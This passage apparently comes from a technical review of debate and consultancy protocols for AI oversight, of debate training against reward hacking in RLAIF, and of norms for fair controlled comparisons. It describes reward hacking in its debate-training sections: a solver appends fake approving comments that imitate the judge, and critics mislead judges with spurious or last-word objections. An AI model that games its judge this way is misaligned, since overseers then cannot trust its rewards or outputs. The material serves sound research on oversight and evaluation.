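| COVID-19, debate | 87% | 43% |
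| COVID-19, consultancy | 64% | 42% |

If half of each science and technology group had started with the right answer, these rates would give a final accuracy of 62.3% for debate and 48.6% for consultancy. With groups this small, debate's 13.8-point lead is only just distinguishable from chance.

In both studies, debate was no better than consultancy at correcting mistakes, but fewer people abandoned a right answer. Forced advocacy would produce this result, since half the consultants argued for a wrong answer and nobody contradicted them. Neither study tested an open consultant, but one that was usually right would mislead fewer people, so these experiments probably overstate how much debate would improve on ordinary use of a good model.

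### Mixed results with model judges

The science and technology study also used language models as judges. Many of these models had already learned the facts, so they started with much higher accuracy than people did.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
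| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the improvement for GPT-5.2 and the drop for Gemma were significant. Debate can therefore make a judge perform worse than it would on its own, particularly if the judge is a small model that cannot assess the arguments.

Claude Sonnet 4 was the only model that judged both protocols. Its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 76.6% with consultancy, about as much as it did with debate. The team also instructed copies of this judge to start with either a true or a false general belief about each topic. After consultancy, accuracy fell from 92% to 75% among copies with true beliefs and rose from 11% to 21% among those with false ones. Debate slightly widened the gap, with accuracy rising from 91% to 93% among copies with true beliefs and falling from 13% to 8% among those with false ones. The averages were almost the same under both protocols, although the judges reacted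 in opposite ways. A model instructed to hold a false belief may not behave like a person who is honestly mistaken, since it could simply be following the instructions.

Rahman and colleagues found that model judges were clearly more accurate on the COVID-19 claims after debate than after consultancy. Qwen2.5-7B was right 70.7% of the time after debate, 19 points more than after consultancy, and GPT-4o scored 69.8% after debate. The speakers had sources to cite, while those in the science and technology study had only their own knowledge. This fits the hidden-text experiments, in which debate helps a model judge most when the speakers bring evidence that the judge lacks.

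## Debate training and single-model training with an AI judge

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that AI judges weaker than the speakers often gain little from reading a finished debate. Debate could still be a good way to train a model if using the judge's verdicts as rewards improves the model's own answers. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* trained debaters and consultants with DPO, which raised the share of verdicts a consultant won from 36% to 52%. But the speakers argued for assigned answers, so the study couldn't show whether training improved the answers they would choose themselves.

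In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), the policy writes its own solutions to mathematics problems. Accuracy rose and then fell under ordinary RLAIF, in which an AI judge rewards each solution. When a critic attacked each solution before the judge decided, accuracy peaked slightly higher and stayed there. Both methods had the same information, but debate also used a much lower learning rate, and no published run separates the effect of the learning rate from that of the critic.

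### A solver with and without a critic

The policy was a model in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights never changed. The team used half of a private set of competition-style problems for training and half for validation. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems on its own. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

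In the baseline, the solver reasons privately and writes a solution. The judge reads it and decides whether the final answer is correct. The team samples eight verdicts, and the solver's reward $r$ is the share in its favour. In debate, a critic also reads the solution and writes a short critique for the judge. The solver again gets $r$, and the critic gets $1-r$. One model plays both solver and critic and learns from both roles.

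The critic has no role after training. Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain in a blog post, also titled *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that they keep only the solver's first answer and don't mind if the critic lies, so long as the solver's answers improve. Both trained policies are therefore tested in the same way, each answering alone.

The team also trained a solver on ground-truth rewards, with a program checking the final answers, as an approximate upper limit.

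| Reward | Runs | Peak validation accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, solver only | 3 | 72.6% | 71.7% |
| Judge, solver and critic | 4 | 74.7% | 73.7% |
| Ground truth | 1 | 77.3% | 75.9% |

The paper's headline figure is the share of the gap between the baseline and ground-truth training that debate closed:

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63} = \frac{2.11}{4.67} \approx 45\%.$$

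This share is very uncertain because all three accuracies contain noise. The published intervals imply that it could be anywhere from roughly 20% to 75%. The real range is wider because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that the same assumption makes their 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak overconfident.

The way the peaks were measured may also favour debate. The accuracy reported for each run comes from the point in training with the best validation results, so a run that stays near its peak for longer has more chances of a lucky high score. The intervals imply about 1,600 validation answers behind each debate peak and 3,200 behind each baseline peak, or standard errors of about 1.1 and 0.8 points. If, for illustration, a debate run passed ten equally good points and a baseline run passed three, luck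 would add about 1.6 points to the debate peak and 0.7 to the baseline peak, a difference of nearly half of debate's lead.

### Why staying at the peak matters more

Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that debate stayed near its peak than that the peak was higher. A developer with the right answers could stop training the baseline at its peak and end up only about two points below debate. But that developer would normally train on the answers directly. AI judges are most useful on tasks without known answers, where the developer sees the reward keep rising and can't tell that accuracy has begun to fall.

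To track the judge's reliability, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. If the judge accepts $a$ right answers and rejects $b$, and accepts $c$ wrong answers and rejects $d$, then

$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{ad - bc}{\sqrt{(a+b)(c+d)(a+c)(b+d)}}.$$

In an invented example, a solver gets 73 of 100 problems right, and the judge accepts 70 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. The MCC is 0.65. If the solver becomes more persuasive but no more accurate, the judge might accept 72 right answers and 22 wrong ones. The average reward rises from 0.80 to 0.94, while the MCC falls to 0.32.

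The baseline's solver followed this pattern, learning to add text that imitated the judge or an approving critic. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions did this. The judge's responses shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. In one problem, a secretary types letters from the top of a pile while the boss keeps adding more. The solver counted 128 possible typing orders and followed its solution with invented comments approving the reasoning, and the judge accepted it. The right count is 704, because the last letter can arrive at several different times.

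In debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer, and the solver didn't develop the same imitations, though it still took unjustified shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

### What the two sides had

| Input | Solver only | Solver and critic |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy, judge and problems | Same | Same |
| Right answers used in the reward | None | None |
| Verdicts per transcript | Eight | Eight |
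| Text for the judge | Solution | Solution and critique |
| Critic | None | The policy itself, trained throughout |
| Share of each batch that trains solutions | All | About half |
| Learning rate | Standard | One quarter of the baseline's |
| Training steps to reach the peak | Fewer | More |
| Word limit on the critic | Not applicable | 50, 100 or 150 words, after trial runs without a limit |

The comparison has information parity because the critic has the same weights as the solver and reads the same problem. The critic's extra text may help a weak judge, but that help is part of the method.

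The comparison lacks compute parity because debate needs more steps and has to generate critiques. The solver and critic also share weights, and half of each batch teaches the model to find mistakes. This could make it a better solver regardless of the judge, or it could interfere with learning to solve problems. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the higher peak comes from the more reliable judge, but they did not train a solver and critic with separate weights.

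Tuning was also unequal. In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, and Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that accuracy collapsed, so the team limited the critique's length. The pooled debate runs include all three limits, and accuracy was similar across them, so the results don't depend on a lucky choice of limit. A developer could also notice, without knowing any right answers, that a critic was winning nearly every debate.

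However, the limit blocks the critic's main way of exploiting the judge, and the baseline had no comparable protection. A penalty for imitating the judge, or a filter that removed such text, would have been a natural addition to the baseline. The solver might have found another way to exploit the judge, but without testing such a safeguard, it isn't clear how much of the baseline's decline came from imitating the judge, which is easy to spot.

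Differences in the prompts probably mattered less. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, while another told it to give the strongest evidence against every solution. After training, the critic behaved the same way with either prompt, because its reward always came from defeating the solver. The team also instructed some solvers to give convincing wrong answers. Training overrode this instruction, and these solvers reached a peak accuracy similar to that of solvers with the normal prompt, with or without a critic.

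### The missing run at the lower learning rate

The most serious gap in the experiment concerns the learning rate, which Kenton and colleagues reduced by a factor of four to keep two-player training stable. Their three baseline runs differ only in random seed, and neither the main text nor Appendices A to E report a baseline run at the lower rate.

The lower learning rate could explain some of debate's stability, because a policy that changes more slowly also takes longer to find the judge's weaknesses. The learning rate multiplied by the share of the batch that trains solutions gives a crude measure of how much the solver changes per step. By this measure, each debate step counts for one eighth of a baseline step, so a full debate run corresponds to the first 12.5% of a baseline run of the same length. Some optimizers rescale their updates, which would make the batch share matter less and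 bring the figure closer to 25%. Either figure would put the end of debate training before the point at which 90% of the baseline's solutions imitated the judge or critic.

Some evidence suggests that debate did more than slow training down. Its validation accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through. When the team played solvers and critics from neighbouring checkpoints against each other, the critic stopped clearly improving after about 25% of training and the solver after about 40%. If debate had only slowed the solver's progress along the baseline's path, the solver should have reached the baseline's peak and then declined, instead of settling at a higher level. But a lower learning rate can also lead to a better final policy, so this evidence isn't conclusive.

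### Other runs as partial controls

Several smaller experiments in the paper narrow down the possible explanations.

In preliminary debate runs, Kenton and colleagues used critics that did not learn during training. These runs did about as well as the baseline or worse, and the team concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. If the runs also used the lower learning rate, they would be evidence that neither this rate nor a second speaker is enough to beat the baseline. But the paper describes the runs in only one sentence, without scores or learning rates.

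Giving the judge more to read was not enough either. In one test, the judge compared two solutions and rewarded the better one, making as many judgments as in the baseline. The solver exploited this judge even faster. In another test, the solver had to write its solution in short numbered steps, which lowered the peak and made the later decline steeper.

The team also weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. Accuracy then held up worst with the solver alone, better with a critic, and best when the solver could also reply to the critique. With that reply, accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. In preliminary runs with the stronger judge, the reply had not helped.

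This ordering seems to favor more debate, but it could also reflect how much each set-up trained the solution turn. For each problem, the training program picks one turn at random and trains the model on that turn. The solution turn therefore gets all the training when there is no critic, half when there is one, and a third when there is also a reply. The set-ups that best resisted exploitation also trained the solution turn least. However, the judge's MCC was much less stable with the weakened judge than with the normal one, even though both had a single critic. If both runs used the reduced learning rate, that rate alone can't be protecting the judge.

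A final experiment tested what limits the critic. The team kept the solver fixed and trained the critic with the right answers. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for reaching the right verdict itself, but improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach it. Because the critic could tell correct solutions from incorrect ones better than it could convince the judge, a better critic may bring little benefit if the judge stays the same.

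### Accuracy can rise while critics fool the judge

Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment on Qwen3-30B-A3B Instruct, in which debate training raised the solver's accuracy but the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. The judge, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, increasingly rejected correct solutions. In the longer version of the protocol, some critics first agreed with a solution and then argued against it in their final statement, to which the solver could not reply.

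The solver can still improve in this situation because its training depends on how much more reward right answers get than wrong ones:

$$\Delta = P(\text{accept}\mid\text{right}) - P(\text{accept}\mid\text{wrong}).$$

In an invented example, 80% of solutions are right, and the judge at first accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. After the critic becomes more aggressive, the judge accepts only 30% of the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. Its accuracy falls from 88% to 43%, but $\Delta$ is still positive, at 25 points, so right answers still earn more than wrong ones. If the solver fools the judge instead, the judge accepts wrong answers almost as often as right ones, and this difference in reward nearly disappears.

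Several differences in set-up could explain why the judge was stable in only one of the two experiments. For example, the Qwen critics could write up to 768 tokens, several times the length of a 150-word critique. Kenton and colleagues saw similar behaviour before they introduced their word limit, so unrestricted critics behaved similarly in both experiments.

The Qwen solver was also already good at its easier problems, and the team limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. Its accuracy rose during training even without a critic, so there was no collapse for debate to prevent. The team ran each protocol with only one random seed, so the experiment is weak evidence about the size of any advantage. Running both experiments' models with the same word limit would test the most likely explanation for the critics' behaviour.

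### Does the critic have to be trained?

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, reached a different conclusion about training the critic. The group imitated the effect of training by choosing among many samples, without changing any model's weights. For each question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution. In some versions, it also wrote 20 replies to each critique. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, estimated the probability that the solution was correct.

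Optimizing a player then means choosing the samples that serve it best. If the solver draws $n$ of its $N$ solutions with replacement and keeps the one with the highest score, it picks the solution ranked $i$ from the bottom with probability

$$\left(\frac{i}{N}\right)^n - \left(\frac{i-1}{N}\right)^n.$$

With 50 solutions, making 10 draws instead of one raises the chance of selecting the top solution from 2% to about 18%. The critic instead keeps the critique that gives the solution the lowest score. The two can be optimized separately, so the team could measure what each contributed.

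On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect. A reply from the solver raised accuracy further on programming problems and ARC-AGI puzzles but lowered it on formal proofs. Optimizing the critic, however, made almost no difference to the solver's accuracy on any of the three tasks.

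Arcadia Alignment also checked whether debate helped only by using more text. It gave a solver working alone a reasoning budget equal to the length of the longest debate. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but the extra reasoning did better on the proofs. Kenton and colleagues had no such control.

The result conflicts with their finding that critics had to train alongside the solver, but the experiments differ in ways that could account for this:

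- Choosing the best of ten or twenty answers applies less pressure than a long training run. A fixed critic might work at first and then fail once the solver has learned to get past it. Arcadia Alignment raises this possibility itself.
- Selection happens separately for each question and can only find answers the model already writes. Reinforcement learning can discover a trick, such as imitating the judge, and use it everywhere. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them did.
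- The "unoptimized" critic was stronger than a single critic would be, because each solution's score was an average over all its critiques. A follow-up analysis found that this averaging had a large effect, while selecting harsher critiques added little except on programming problems with replies. Kenton and colleagues' solver faced a single critique in each debate.
- Arcadia's critics had no private reasoning and had to attack every solution. They often listed several mistaken objections before finding a real flaw, which made the judge suspicious.

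The null result is also uncertain. The main experiments used only 28 questions, partly because generating the samples cost about \$500 per question, and the estimates were too noisy to rule out a small benefit. Optimizing the critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, because the stronger critiques contained working counterexamples. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that a critic helped only when it classified solutions better than the judge, and in a long training run a fixed critic could lose that advantage as the solver's mistakes become subtler.

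The deciding experiment would train Kenton and colleagues' policy with no critic, with a frozen copy of the starting policy as the critic, and with a critic that keeps learning. All three runs would use the lower learning rate and the same number of solver updates, and both critics would have the same prompt and word limit. If accuracy didn't fall without a critic, the slower training would explain the main result. If accuracy fell only without a critic, and both critics worked equally well, a prompted critic would be enough, as Arcadia's results suggest. There would be good evidence that the solver and critic need to train against each other only if accuracy fell in the first two runs but not with the learning critic.

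## How to run and report a controlled comparison

The missing baseline run in the debate-training study could have used the existing problems, judge and policy. Experimenters can catch most gaps like this by setting a few norms before training starts. Some of these norms come from published work, and the rest are new proposals that follow from the definition of information parity.

### State the question and list the inputs

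Researchers should state before their results whether they held the inputs or the cost fixed, because a method can win one comparison and lose the other. This is a new proposal, and it would stop readers from taking good value for money as evidence of a better algorithm.

The paper should also publish a table of every input to each method, including labels that were collected but not kept, so that a method isn't credited with a gain that came from an unlisted input. Such inputs are easy to miss. *Less Data, Better Alignment* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained Mistral 7B on 1,871 answers labelled good or bad. The model scored 7.50 out of ten on MT-Bench, against 7.08 for DPO with 10,000 preference pairs. The method used less than a fifth as many training examples as DPO, but the team picked them from 54,236 answers. Three evaluator models and a critic had scored every one of those answers,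 making about 217,000 model judgments.

The same team's controls show how to separate the effects of the components in such a package. With the same loss and the same number of examples, a random sample of the answers gave 7.10, and the answers that a single evaluator rated highest gave 7.18. So the gain came from the choice of examples, not their number.

### Equalize in both directions

Suppose a paper reports that method A, which uses a reward model trained on outside labels, beats method B, which has no reward model. The experimenter can make the comparison fair by giving B the reward model or by removing it from A, but the two comparisons can give different results. The proposed norm, which is also new, is to run both.

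In this invented example, method A without the outside model uses a reward model fitted to the labels both methods share. Method B with the outside model learns from extra pairs that the outside model has ranked. Each figure is the mean win rate of five training runs, with a standard deviation of two points across the runs in each cell.

| Invented win rates | With the outside reward model | Without it |
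|---|---|---|
| Method A | 70% | 62% |
| Method B | 64% | 60% |

Write $y_{A1}$ for A's mean with the reward model, $y_{A0}$ for its mean without it, and likewise for B. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{average method effect} &= \tfrac12\big[(y_{A1}-y_{B1})+(y_{A0}-y_{B0})\big]\\
\text{average input effect} &= \tfrac12\big[(y_{A1}-y_{A0})+(y_{B1}-y_{B0})\big]\\
\text{interaction} &= (y_{A1}-y_{B1})-(y_{A0}-y_{B0})
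\end{aligned}$$

| Quantity (invented) | Estimate in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reported lead: A with the model, B without | 10 | 7.3 to 12.7 |
| Method effect, both with the model | 6 | 3.3 to 8.7 |
| Method effect, both without it | 2 | −0.7 to 4.7 |
| Average method effect | 4 | 2.1 to 5.9 |
| Average input effect | 6 | 4.1 to 7.9 |
| Interaction | 4 | 0.2 to 7.8 |

The reported ten-point lead is the sum of the two average effects, so most of it came from the reward model. The interaction means that A gains more from the reward model than B does. An experimenter who only gave B the reward model would report a six-point advantage for A. One who only removed it from A would report a two-point advantage and could not rule out a true difference of zero.

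The intervals come from the variation between runs. Each cell's mean has a standard error of $2/\sqrt5$, or 0.89 points. Each average effect has that same standard error, because it uses all four cells, but the interaction has a standard error twice as large. Measuring an interaction as precisely as an average effect therefore takes four times as many runs.

Few published comparisons have enough runs for this. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, concludes that most small gains reported from one to three runs would not survive their own variance. It puts the price of resolving a five-point gap at 16 runs and recommends stating the number of runs next to the claim. A textbook rule gives a similar figure. For an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of $\delta$ points, each method needs about

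$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs. In the invented example $\sigma$ is 2, so confirming the two-point effect would take 16 runs per cell.

Because $n$ depends on the square of $\sigma$, reducing the noise can be more efficient than adding runs. In one experiment in *What Broke & Why*, models with weights stored in a 4-bit format varied a third as much between runs as models in the usual 16-bit format. This cut the number of runs needed from 56 to about seven. Both methods would have to use the same format, and the conclusion might hold only for that format.

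Repeated runs do not show how much a result depends on the choice of test questions. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* estimates this with a paired bootstrap, which resamples the questions many times and compares both protocols on each resample. The paper also scores every protocol on the same questions, excluding any question where at least one protocol failed to produce a usable result. Otherwise, a protocol that fails to produce usable results on hard questions would be scored on an easier set.

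### Starting model, tuning and stopping

Both methods should start from the same checkpoint, unless the claim is about the whole training recipe. If the starting checkpoints differ, the result may depend on earlier training, as it could have when Hong and colleagues compared ORPO with Zephyr.

*The Growth Path Is the Missing Half of Neural Networks* (2026) offers a workable protocol for tuning. The researchers chose settings on five tuning seeds by a fixed rule, and they counted their new method's settings towards its search budget. They then froze those settings and ran each comparison once on five fresh seeds. Before these runs, they had also written down the main metrics and the thresholds for a verdict. This protocol prevents researchers from rewarding a method for a larger search or choosing the measure of success after seeing the scores.

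A search that is large enough for building a good system may be too small for comparing two methods. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026), which covers reinforcement learning on control tasks, searches on continuous-control tasks often found strong settings well before the ranking of the algorithms settled. The paper suggests 25 to 50 trials per algorithm as a compromise.

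The rule for choosing a checkpoint is also part of the method. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) argues that an algorithm without such a rule is incomplete. The study tested image classifiers on kinds of images absent from their training. Each algorithm got 20 random tuning trials, and the team repeated the whole study three times, including the tuning, so that the error bars would reflect luck in the search. Ordinary training then did as well as the specialized methods. According to *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings* (2021), Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also found that most of the gains on one benchmark disappeared when test images were no longer used for selection.

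Alignment experiments run the same risk when the experimenters know the right answers but the intended users would not. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), strong models learned from a weaker model's labels. They were scored on how much of the performance gap they closed between the weak supervisor and a strong model trained on true labels. On language tasks, choosing the checkpoint with the best true accuracy closed 10 percentage points more of the gap than choosing it using the weak labels, and 15 more than training to the end. The researchers call using the true labels this way cheating and do not accept it as a valid method.

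Several stopping rules need no ground truth. The experimenter can fix the number of updates after pilot runs, cap the KL divergence, or monitor performance on held-out labels of the same kind as the training labels, although Mahadik and colleagues found that held-out preference loss predicted win rate poorly. The experimenter can also use an automatic detector. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop RLHF on Llama 2 7B, and the resulting policy did better than one trained with a KL penalty.

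A complete rule, with invented numbers, might be to train for 2,000 updates, stop earlier if the KL divergence passes 20 or the detector raises an alarm at two checkpoints in a row, and score the last checkpoint. The paper can also report the peak score if it says that finding the peak required true answers. A large difference between the peak and the final score, like the one in Kenton and colleagues' runs without a critic, is a warning about the method.

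### Count each cost separately

*Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why a single measure of resource use is not enough. Nash methods treat alignment as a game between two policies and look for a policy that no other would beat on average. The paper's method, DENPO, trains a second policy, the explorer, to supply informative answers for comparison. The paper compares DENPO with INPO, an earlier Nash method that has no explorer, and XPO, an online version of DPO that encourages exploration. Each method was used to train Llama 3 8B Instruct on 20,000 prompts per iteration.

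| Cost per iteration | XPO | INPO | DENPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers generated | 320,000 | 160,000 | 160,000 |
| Preference queries | Not applicable | 200,000 | 160,000 |
| Judge evaluations | 320,000 | 400,000 | 320,000 |
| Tokens | 100 million | 54 million | 68 million |
| GPU-hours | 12.5 | 7.2 | 15.9 |
| Optimizer steps | 217 | 109 | 311 |

DENPO needs fewer preference queries than INPO but more than twice as many GPU-hours, so their ranking can depend on which of the two is held equal. Two iterations of INPO use 400,000 queries and about 14 GPU-hours. With 400,000 queries, DENPO can also finish two iterations, after which it led INPO by 4.4 points on AlpacaEval with GPT-4o mini as the judge. About 14 GPU-hours is not quite enough for one DENPO iteration, and after one iteration DENPO was still behind INPO on AlpacaEval.

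If queries and compute are both converted into money, the result depends on the prices used. An iteration of DENPO uses 40,000 fewer preference queries than one of INPO, but 8.75 more GPU-hours. If a GPU-hour costs \$2, an assumed price, DENPO's iteration is cheaper whenever a query costs more than about 0.04 cents. At the six cents that Lee and colleagues estimated for an AI label, it would save almost \$2,400. If a reward model on the developer's own machines answers the queries at almost no cost, INPO's iteration is cheaper. When a paper reports queries and GPU-hours separately, readers can apply their own prices.

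Giving both methods equal compute can also make a comparison unfair. In one matched test, INPO ran for six iterations (46 GPU-hours) and DENPO for three (48 GPU-hours). DENPO scored 57.9% and INPO 45.6%. But INPO's best earlier checkpoint scored 54.0%, so most of DENPO's 12-point lead came from training INPO past its peak. The test used one seed, and picking INPO's best checkpoint requires the benchmark scores. It would be fairer to use the extra compute for whatever helps the baseline most, such as more answers per prompt.

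The size of DENPO's lead depends on tuning too. After three iterations, DENPO was ahead by 4.6 points when each method used its best of four step sizes, but behind by 1.7 at INPO's default step size. INPO did best with the smallest step size tried and DENPO with the largest, so a wider search might have improved either.

### Length bias

Both model and human judges tend to prefer longer answers, and some training methods lengthen answers more than others. A win rate that isn't adjusted for length may therefore reflect length as well as quality. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of spoken dialogue systems, measured a bias towards longer responses of 17.3% for model judges and 12.9% for people.

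Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, estimate what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m-\theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi\,\tanh\big(\Delta/s\big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m-\psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big).$$

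Here $m$ is the model under test, $b$ the reference model, $\Delta$ the difference in length between their answers, $s$ the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ the difficulty of instruction $x$. The $\tanh$ function flattens out, so extra length brings smaller gains as answers get longer. After fitting, the team sets the length term to zero and averages the predictions over all instructions.

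As an invented example, suppose $\phi$ is 0.8 and a model writes answers one standard deviation longer than the reference model's. The length term is then $0.8\tanh(1)$, or 0.61. If the two models are otherwise equal, the raw win rate is 65% and the length-controlled win rate is 50%.

The correction made a large difference. When Dubois and colleagues asked the same GPT-4 model to be concise or to give as much detail as possible, its raw win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. With the correction, it ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. Across 38 models, the correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on answers, from 0.94 to 0.98.

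Some sensitivity to length remained, and Claude 2.1 still gained five points on the controlled measure when asked for detail. The regression can also correct too much, since a longer answer is sometimes better because it contains more. A developer could try to exploit the regression by cutting off answers where the model does badly, so that it attributes the losses to their short length. Dubois and colleagues added a mild penalty on the length coefficient to prevent this. Reporting the raw win rate, the controlled win rate and the average length together lets readers see how much the result depends on the correction.

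### Judges related to the training labels

A model acting as a judge may favour students trained on data it wrote. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash each write training answers for a copy of Mistral 7B, then had both models judge the two students. The leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of both judges' win rates for that student. When the students learned by imitating the answers, the score was 23.6%. Two evenly matched students would produce about that score if each judge gave its own student 62% of the wins.

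The bias was much smaller when the judge had supplied only preference labels, with a leakage score of 5.2% for DPO. A judge that also provided the training data can therefore bias a comparison towards imitation over feedback. Sharma and colleagues used the critic as the judge, so their result may overstate the benefit of imitating a strong model.

Using another model from the same company reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The score was 8.9% with closely related judges and 2.8% with older relatives. It was close to zero for GPT-4o paired with Llama 3.3, so no standard correction would fit every pair. Adjusting for length hardly changed the estimates in *Play Favorites* (2025) of how much judges favour their own and related models' answers. Li and colleagues had more success calibrating on held-out examples, which cut their measure of biased errors from 17.8 to 7.3.

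It is safest to use a judge from a model family that supplied no training data to either method. Yao and colleagues use GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.7 as independent judges, and report a score based on their labelling model's family only to check whether the policy learned the labels. The two kinds of score can give opposite results. The policy trained on randomly chosen answers beat its starting model on 78.3% of prompts by the labelling-family score, but on MT-Bench, with GPT-4o as the judge, it scored 7.10 against the starting model's 7.41.

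### Comparing at equal KL divergence

A policy can look better than another only because it has trained further. To account for this, Tang and colleagues treated KL divergence from the SFT model, rather than compute, as the budget. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) supports this practice within one algorithm. In its reinforcement learning runs, the true reward depended only on the KL divergence, and a stronger KL penalty worked like stopping training earlier.

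Different algorithms can optimize by different amounts at the same KL. With best-of-$n$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $n$ answers, KL grows roughly as $\log n$, so doubling the number of samples adds only about 0.7. In reinforcement learning without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. Reinforcement learning used far more KL for the same improvement, but its peak true reward was higher. Best-of-$n$ would therefore look better in a comparison at a small KL, even though reinforcement learning would look better if each method were measured at its peak. A policy can also change in ways that raise its KL without affecting the reward.

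The right KL depends on the number of labels as well. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma_R\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ the number of comparisons, $p$ the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt and $\sigma_R$ the spread of the true rewards. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving further cannot raise this limit and risks reward hacking. Ten times as many labels raise the useful KL by about 2.3. The law also fitted experiments in which a 70-billion-parameter reward model stood in for people. If one method has 5,000 labels and the other 50,000, any single KL limit will suit one of them better.

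Experimenters can plot each method's score against KL and mark where its stopping rule ended the run, which avoids having to choose a single point. The plot is also useful for DPO and its relatives. According to *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), their win rates also fall after too much optimization, and adding a length correction to the training loss shifts the curve but does not remove the decline.

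### When a protocol makes judges agree

Accuracy can hide a change in how readily judges approve. In this invented example, 80 of 100 solutions are right.

| Invented verdicts | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions accepted, of 80 | 78 | 68 |
| Wrong solutions accepted, of 20 | 16 | 6 |
| Accuracy | 82% | 82% |
| Macro-F1 | 60 | 75 |
| Acceptance rate for right solutions minus that for wrong ones | 17.5 points | 55 points |

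The consultancy verdicts barely distinguish right solutions from wrong ones, but this lowers accuracy only slightly because most solutions are right. If only half the solutions were right and the acceptance rates stayed the same, accuracy would be 59% for consultancy and 78% for debate.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* uses macro-F1 for this reason. It also notes that accepting a wrong solution during training teaches the policy that flawed reasoning is fine, while rejecting a right one only withholds a reward. In the three pairings where debate helped, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted was 7 to 10 percentage points lower than under consultancy. A paper should report the acceptance rates for both right and wrong solutions so that readers can calculate any other measure.

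### Objections

The number of combinations to test grows quickly with the number of inputs. Five inputs that can each be present or absent give 32 combinations, or 160 runs with five seeds each. But papers usually already include two of the four conditions in a two-by-two design, so adding the other two only doubles the work. With more inputs, experimenters can screen them in small runs and repeat only the important conditions at full size. *Staged Factorial Screening for Budget-Constrained Micro-Pretraining* (2026) confirmed its screening results with six selected conditions, three training budgets and five seeds, for a total of 90 short runs.

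In that study, the training budget explained about 60% of the variation in scores, and the interaction between budget and condition explained another 11%. Because the advantage of one condition over another varied with the budget, small runs can help identify which inputs to test but should not supply the final estimate.

Another objection is that some inputs are essential to the method. Debate with one speaker is consultancy, and PPO cannot train without a reward. The experimenter can replace such an input with one that adds no evidence, such as a reward model fitted to the shared labels, or give the baseline a matching input, as in double consultancy or the series of baselines for a judge who cannot see the source text. If neither is possible, the experiment can still show that the method and its input are worth using together, but not how much of the gain came from the method.

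Results under parity at one budget may also be a poor guide to results at another. DENPO trailed INPO on AlpacaEval after one iteration and led after two, with the same prompts throughout. Testing at three budgets, each about twice the last, would reveal many such reversals. An experimenter who can test at only one budget should state that budget in the claim.

### A one-page reporting template

| Entry | What to report | Error it prevents | Origin |
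|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Fixed inputs or fixed cost, and the exact claim | Taking good value for a better algorithm | New proposal |
| Inputs | For each method: labels collected and kept, their source and detail, prompts, reward models and their training data, material shown to the judge | Crediting the method with an unlisted input | New proposal |
| Equalized runs | Scores with the extra input given to the baseline, and with it taken from the favoured method | Overlooking an interaction | New proposal |
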